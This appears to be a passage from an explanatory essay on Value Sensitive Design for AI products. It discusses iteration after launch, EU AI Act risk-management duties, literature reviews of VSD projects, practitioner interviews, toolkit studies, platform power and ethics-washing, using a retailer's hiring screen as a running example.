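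Many teams first hear of VSD when their product already has users. They can begin with evidence that a new project lacks, such as complaints, records of past decisions and accounts from people with experience of the system. A team whose hiring screen has run for two years could sensibly start by rereading a random sample of rejected applications. It could then interview some of those applicants and write the working definitions afterwards. It would also have to look for people who had stopped applying, since they no longer appear in the records.

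Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, discuss American software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor may trust the score over the patient's account of their drug use, so a patient with a wrong score can lose both treatment and credibility. De Reuver and colleagues make the provider responsible for noticing and correcting such problems. Pozzi and Tacq object that this helps little when the provider does nothing, and they want VSD to offer tools to groups with no formal power over a system, such as patient activists.

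Their model is Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It adds workers' reviews to the site's pages, so that others can judge whether a task is worth taking, and puts workers in touch with one another. Its designers could do this without controlling the platform, but they could not give workers a minimum wage just by providing better information.

### How much a late round can change

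Many insiders also face the limits Turkopticon faced. De Reuver and colleagues concede that after launch, changes mostly affect a platform's boundary, such as its entry rules or rating system, because other companies depend on the core. This is one form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known.

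For an AI product, the boundary usually means the interface, thresholds, filters and instructions. Changing these can matter a great deal, as the flags on Wikipedia showed, but it cannot repair a model that learned the wrong target. If the retailer's screening tool predicts which applicants recruiters used to like, a new interface will not make it predict who would do the job well.

A team can keep more options open by planning for later rounds from the start. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend making technology adaptable, so that people can modify it, and flexible, so that they can use the same product in different ways. The retailer might keep the records it would need to train a model on a different target, and negotiate advance notice of its supplier's updates. But keeping old applications for this purpose conflicts with applicants' privacy, so the retailer would need their consent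 and a time limit.

Van der Weij and colleagues also recommend "value robustness", which means choosing a design that stays good enough if people come to understand or rank values differently. Suppose one model scores 9 out of 10 on today's definition of fairness and 3 on a likely future one, while another scores 7 on both. They would choose the second because its average is higher. But a model with the higher average can still have an unacceptable score on one definition, so the team should also set a minimum score for each.

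Repeated consultation burdens the people consulted. A panel of 12 that met for two hours after every monthly release would give up a combined 288 hours a year. None of the works discussed here measured how quickly such a panel would tire, but the cookie team's users grew weary of much smaller requests. Meeting twice a year would reduce the total to 48 hours, and the team could call extra meetings when a trigger required one. The team should also pay panel members, replace some of them each year, and tell them what changed because of their advice.

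Fast release schedules are a harder problem. De Reuver and colleagues note that pressure to launch leaves platform companies little time to think about controls. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023) describes generative AI as an extreme case, in which companies race to stay ahead and have hardly any time to consider values. A team that releases a new version every week and needs six weeks for interviews will have released six more versions by the time it has the findings. It can run automated tests on every version, but it should save interviews for questions that will still matter several versions later, such as what applicants mean by a fair rejection.

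Defenders of VSD can answer all three objections with the founders' motto, "progress, not perfection". A late change to an interface is better than no change, and two consultations a year are better than none. This reply is fair for values that a product promotes, where any improvement counts, but it is a poor excuse for violating a value the product must respect. A retailer whose screen discriminates should withdraw it until it meets the limit, even if it discriminates less than the previous version.

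### The duty in European law

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 9, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9 Risk Management System*, requires risk management to be a "continuous iterative process" throughout a system's life cycle, with regular reviews. The article covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would probably not apply to a discourteous rejection letter.

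The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, which would include the hiring screen, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* interprets separate duties to monitor systems on the market and report serious incidents as having applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

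## How often projects complete the cycle and what stops them

Few published VSD projects report any iteration, although VSD's founders have long recommended it. The AI Act will require some companies to iterate by revisiting their systems' risks repeatedly.

### What the reviews counted

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched four academic libraries and the VSD lab's website for papers published from 1996 to 2016. They could read 219, of which 106 belonged to neighbouring fields and applied none of the three investigations. Another 63 only discussed what particular values mean, 22 contributed a technique, and 11 proposed extending the method. That left 17 projects that had developed a technology using conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, and four of these reported any iteration between the investigations.

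Two of those four were the cookie project and the software company's shared store of code. The others concerned bus travel for blind and deaf-blind people and why people contribute to Wikipedia. The studies of bus drivers and of apps for monitoring teenagers covered all three investigations but reported no iteration.

Most of the 219 papers never set out to build anything, so four out of 17 is a better measure of success than 17 out of 219. The four may be an undercount, because conference papers are short and researchers may publish a later round separately or not at all. Classifying a project from its paper also takes judgement. Winkler and Spiekermann list the cookie team's empirical work before its technical work, but in Friedman and Hendry's account the team examined old browsers first and tested its own browser with users later.

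The 17 papers were often vague about other steps too. Only three described a specific method for identifying stakeholders. Seven noted that values might conflict, but the only structured method any of them offered for handling such conflicts was value dams and flows.

Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, did a similar review for AI. They found 474 studies from 2000 to 2024 with "value sensitive design" in the abstract and kept 37 that applied the method to AI. Of these, 34 included a conceptual investigation, 21 included all three kinds, and only one reported iteration.

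Cociancig and Heuer also cite a 2023 review by Gerdes and Frandsen as evidence that VSD researchers often neglect technical investigations. Cociancig and Heuer did not find the same neglect in the 37 AI projects, most of which included some technical work. But much of that work consisted of translating values into design requirements, and the researchers rarely explained how they did so.

The figure of one in 37 depends on a narrow definition. Cociancig and Heuer mention several studies in which researchers refined a prototype after feedback, so they apparently do not count this as repeating an investigation. They also excluded modified versions of VSD, such as the VSAD method behind Wikipedia's recruitment tool, but defined AI broadly enough to include virtual reality. Only one of the studies mentioned generative AI, so the review provides very little evidence about products built on general-purpose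 models.

AI projects may be no worse at iterating than older ones. If the one AI study that iterated was among the 21 with all three investigations, the two reviews include five projects that iterated, four of them in the older group. If the five were distributed at random, four or more would fall in that group about one time in nine. The reviews also used different criteria. Neither compared the products of teams that iterated with those of teams that did not, so they cannot show how much the missing rounds matter.

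*Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), a more recent paper, does report repeated cycles. It concerns model cards, the standard documents that describe how a model was made and what it is for. The researchers studied widely used repositories and shadowed people at work to see where these documents fail. They then reduced existing guidance to a few constraints, including that the cards should fit engineers' tools and review routines. Iteration is probably easier for a project like this because a document takes much less work to revise than a trained model, and its users are close at hand.

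### Seven processes a team could follow

Teams might iterate more if they had clear instructions. In 2023, reviewers searched 593 papers on designing AI and found only six processes with concrete steps. A web search added a seventh. Three of the seven are already familiar: IEEE 7000, VSAD, and Umbrello and van de Poel's four phases. In Z-Inspection, specialists from different fields work through scenarios to find ethical problems in a system. Teams use RSMLC (requirements specification for machine-learned components) to check whether the data and the model represent their setting properly. The other two are Microsoft's HAX Workbook and a process from the consultancy PwC.

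| Process | Phases covered | Practical guidance | Where the values come from | Tests prototypes against values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Mostly early | Detailed | A list and stakeholders | No |
| Z-Inspection | Mostly early | Little | A list and stakeholders | No |
| VSAD | All | Good on algorithms, thin on people | Stakeholders | Yes |
| RSMLC | Mostly early | Good on data and models, thin on people | Stakeholders | No |
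| Umbrello and van de Poel | Up to prototyping, which continues after release | Some | Lists and stakeholders | Yes |
| HAX Workbook | Early | A workbook | Microsoft's principles | No |
| PwC | All | Little | A list | No |

The processes with the most detailed instructions, IEEE 7000 and the HAX Workbook, concentrate on the start of a project, so a team following either would have little help when users' complaints gave it reason to begin a second round. PwC's process continues through monitoring but has no explicit step for identifying stakeholders. The HAX Workbook and PwC's process both start from fixed values. This saves time, but a retailer that used one of them for its hiring screen might never learn that rejected applicants care about courtesy.

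VSAD comes closest to the full cycle, but its instructions for the first step consist of little more than identifying the stakeholders and understanding their values. It is also unusual in having been tested in practice, on Wikipedia. Most of the support for the seven processes comes from conceptual case studies, which describe on paper how a process would apply.

### Values work inside companies

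Reviews of academic papers provide little evidence about ordinary companies, which have less reason to publish their design work. Varanasi and Goyal (2023), in *It is currently hodgepodge*, interviewed 23 people from 10 organisations who helped to build or oversee AI products and had to consider values such as fairness and privacy. Fifteen worked for large companies, and their jobs ranged from engineering to policy. The study was about "responsible AI" in general, but a VSD team in the same companies would face the same managers and deadlines. A recruitment agency chose people who were already active in this work, so the study probably gives a more favourable picture than the average workplace would.

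In some organisations, no one was officially responsible for values. Employees who cared about them persuaded colleagues and looked for training on top of their normal work. A product manager at an energy company recalled joining a team where "nobody really believed in it". Five participants described the strain of leading such efforts, and two talked about people giving them up.

Elsewhere, senior managers chose the values. This brought the work funding and attention across the company but left engineers with little to discuss. One engineer said that by the time a project reached them, "the ethics of it was cleared". An engineer in that position who discovers a conflict between two values while training a model has no obvious way to reopen the conceptual work.

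Familiar values also got attention at the expense of others. Eighteen of the 23 participants were comfortable talking about privacy and security, which often had dedicated teams. Explainability was less familiar. Three participants said they gave low priority to values that had no benchmark. A value such as courtesy to rejected applicants would get little attention because it is unfamiliar and has no benchmark.

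Several participants dreaded discoveries late in a project, even though these are the reason for iterating. A machine-learning engineer said that a fairness problem usually meant changing the model "from the ground-up", because the fault lay in the data. The team might have to collect the data again and repeat the company's approval process. Another engineer was more positive, since a late change can still prevent harm if made before release.

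Clients could stop the work as well. One team building a model to automate street lighting wanted to prioritise areas with more crime to improve safety. The client objected that people there would vandalise the lights again and repairs would pile up. The team had identified the value tension but could not make the client care about it, and dropped the matter after raising it several times.

Practitioners found ways around some of these obstacles. One engineer took colleagues to meet the communities in India that would use their healthcare model. A user researcher had colleagues argue from one another's roles to bring out disagreements early. Varanasi and Goyal call these methods "value levers", Katie Shilton's term for activities that start a conversation about values during normal design work. Shilton developed the idea partly in response to complaints that VSD takes a long time and often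 needs specialists.

One company offered half-hour sessions with an expert. In one session, a team was arguing about how to explain its system's choices to users. The expert asked them to imagine a woman who has had a miscarriage and is still shown content about babies. Even an accurate explanation of why she sees it could be painful. The example gave the team a much more specific problem to discuss than whether explanations are good.

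Most of the levers brought together people who already worked on the product. Varanasi and Goyal found little evidence of levers that directly involved users' communities, apart from the visits to India. The interviews show that practitioners valued these activities, but the researchers did not measure whether the products improved.

### Time and skills

Varanasi and Goyal's own study gives a rough idea of what empirical work costs. Their study of 23 people took three months, with interviews averaging 65 minutes. Each participant received a $75 voucher, for a total of $1,725, so most of the cost would have been the researchers' time. One interviewee said that teams usually had to finish their work on values within a month or two.

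Many teams save time by interviewing fewer people. Cociancig and Heuer report that researchers applying VSD to AI often rely on small samples because empirical work is expensive. They suggest using public debates and online forums as an additional source. These cost little to use, and San Francisco's school district might have learned from them that parents were confused. They would be less useful for learning about the retailer's warehouse applicants, who may not know that software rejected them and so have no reason to post about it.

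The work also needs a combination of skills that few people have. Among Varanasi and Goyal's participants, twelve had a technical background, four came from business and one had specialised in ethics. A policy adviser complained of "ineffective moralizing", in which colleagues discussed values without asking whether or how they applied to the product. In healthcare, a team may need medical knowledge to tell whether a model that predicts an illness more often in one ethnic group is biased, because the illness may be more common in that group.

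Cociancig and Heuer found recommendations in the literature for several of VSD's weaknesses, but none for the lack of iteration. They propose closer cooperation between disciplines, which should help with skills but will probably take more time.

### What a toolkit can add

Universities and companies publish toolkits so that people without training can do some of this work quickly. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) compared two of them in four online workshops with 17 early-career researchers. Nokia's AI Design toolkit is a website with answer boxes and short prompts, such as a suggestion to include human oversight. MIT's AI Blindspot cards give examples and recommendations.

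The participants first matched Nokia's prompts to the thirteen standard VSD values. They and the researchers agreed on 17 of the 20 cards. Almost all the participants struggled with calmness and courtesy, and four saw these as by-products rather than primary concerns. The participants then worked alone, using each toolkit in turn to list ways to make a fictional health chatbot responsible.

Participants came up with 153 ideas using Nokia's toolkit and 77 using MIT's. Nokia's led to more ideas whichever toolkit people used first, but it had 20 cards, while the researchers included only seven of MIT's. Nokia's therefore produced about 8 ideas per card and MIT's 11. Everyone had also studied Nokia's cards during the matching exercise. Two of the four researchers work at Nokia Bell Labs, although they removed the maker's name from the copy participants used.

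The comments are more informative than the totals. Participants liked Nokia's open questions for starting a discussion and MIT's examples for learning about unfamiliar problems. One pointed out that a user could type anything into Nokia's boxes and still be congratulated. Another said the toolkit had repeated questions about whether they had considered something, and the honest answer was "no, and I didn't have time to".

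The participants were 16 students and one postdoctoral researcher. They had no client, and nobody was waiting to release their chatbot, so the workshops could not test whether a toolkit helps with the obstacles that Varanasi and Goyal's practitioners described. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and fairly uniform, and recommend repeating the study with other groups.

### Who can refuse a feature

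The street-lighting team's client had the final say, so more time and better tools would not have helped. Friedman and Hendry list power among VSD's "grand challenges" and accept that the method does not yet explain how to handle power differences among stakeholders. A stakeholder analysis can show that rejected applicants matter a great deal, but it does not give them any power over the decision. If the retailer releases a feature that value dams and flows would rule out, the objectors have no further recourse within VSD.

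The retailer's control of the data makes this worse, because only the retailer has the records to check whether the screen rejects one group more often, and it can decide not to look. It could let a panel of past applicants commission an independent check of the records with names removed, but it would have a reason to refuse if it expected an embarrassing result.

The retailer may also depend on somebody more powerful. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) examine what happens when a team builds on a system that others control. They recommend considering how centralised the system is, whether the team works on its core or its edge, when others can use their power, and which investigations this affects. The timing matters because a platform's owner can block a design in advance by withholding data, or reject the finished product,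 so a team could complete all three investigations and still have its app refused by an app store.

Apple's control of the iPhone shows both the harm and the benefit of such power. Some apps had found a way to locate people without permission, by reading the identifying numbers of network devices and looking them up in public databases. In 2017 Apple cut off access to these numbers, which protected users' privacy but also disabled apps that needed them to provide network services. The makers of those apps could not choose a different way of protecting privacy that would have kept the apps working. Apple later required apps to ask permission before tracking people, which put one company's idea of privacy into a vast number of products at once.

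Jacobs and colleagues conclude that meaningful use of VSD is practically impossible for outside developers on a platform like this. That seems too strong, since, as they concede, a developer can always collect less data than the platform allows. The retailer can decide how many applications its recruiters read and whether a rejected person can appeal, whatever its model's supplier does. Its main difficulty is with values that depend on the supplier's part of the system, such as the privacy of people in the original training data.

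Spreading power more widely creates other problems. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many independent computers maintain. After an attacker took about $55 million from a fund on it, the main developers proposed an update to reverse the theft, putting restoring trust ahead of the principle that nobody can alter the record. They could not impose the update, because the miners, who run the computers that validate transactions, had to install it. Most did, but a minority refused, and the system split in two. The split gave everyone with enough computing power the version they wanted, but applicants who object to a retailer's hiring screen cannot set up a rival one and make the retailer use it.

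Among other remedies, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that developers can choose a platform that suits their values, which helps if there is a real alternative. The retailer could compare suppliers on what they disclose and how much notice they give of updates, then write these terms into its contract. It would have a harder time protecting itself against a supplier that changes its terms when the contract ends.

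Groups can also put pressure on a platform. Protest worked for the residents of St Paul, but they knew about the plan they opposed and lived in the same city. Rejected applicants are scattered and may not know that a screening system exists. A trade union or a charity for jobseekers would have a better chance of bringing them together.

The platform's owner could apply VSD to the core of the system, so that better choices reach every product built on it. This is the most efficient remedy if the owner is willing, but it leaves other people's values dependent on the judgement of one company with its own commercial interests.

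Finally, Jacobs and colleagues want regulators to limit the power of dominant platforms and monitor how they use it. They discuss the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which was then a proposal and became law in 2022. The draft would have required the largest platforms to let businesses and users take their data elsewhere, and to let businesses complain to the authorities. Rules like these can strengthen a developer against a platform, but they do much less for someone the developer's product rejects, who may be neither a business customer nor a user. More competition among suppliers would not by itself make any of them reveal their training data.

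The Wikipedia recruitment project suggests a simpler condition for success, which is that the people affected can refuse what the researchers propose. The researchers had to listen because organisers could ignore their lists and the community could stop the researchers from editing. A company could create a similar condition by agreeing in writing, before anyone knows what an outside panel will object to, that the panel can delay a release. Without that right the panel can only advise, though few managers would welcome granting it.

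### Values as publicity

A company can also complete every step and change nothing important. Critics call this ethics-washing: using the language of ethics to avoid controversy or regulation. One of Varanasi and Goyal's participants, a research director helping teams at a large technology company make language models explainable, feared that explainable AI was "largely an exercise in persuasion", meant to make people like the product. Two other participants had similar worries about privacy and trust. If a company advertises its product as completely responsible, people may rely on it more than they should.

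VSD is open to this kind of misuse because its early steps produce material, such as stakeholder maps and workshop photographs, that looks good in a company report whether or not anyone used the findings. Varanasi and Goyal describe certification as one way to make a company's practice more consistent. A certifier can bring lawyers, managers and engineers together early, and the process may include tests for bias. But their account of these benefits comes from the policy director of a firm that sells certification, and such firms depend on the companies they assess.

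Mixed motives are not always a problem. The same policy director argued that companies start these programmes to prepare for new laws, and that this aim wins executives' support. If a retailer repairs a biased hiring screen mainly to improve its reputation, applicants still benefit.

Asking what changed is therefore more useful. Before release, a company could publish its requirements and the results that would make it stop. Afterwards, it could list the features it changed or dropped and the objections it rejected, with reasons. Zhu and colleagues did much of this for the Wikipedia tool, and they included disappointing results. University researchers could do so at little risk, but a retailer that admitted its hiring screen had failed might be sued.
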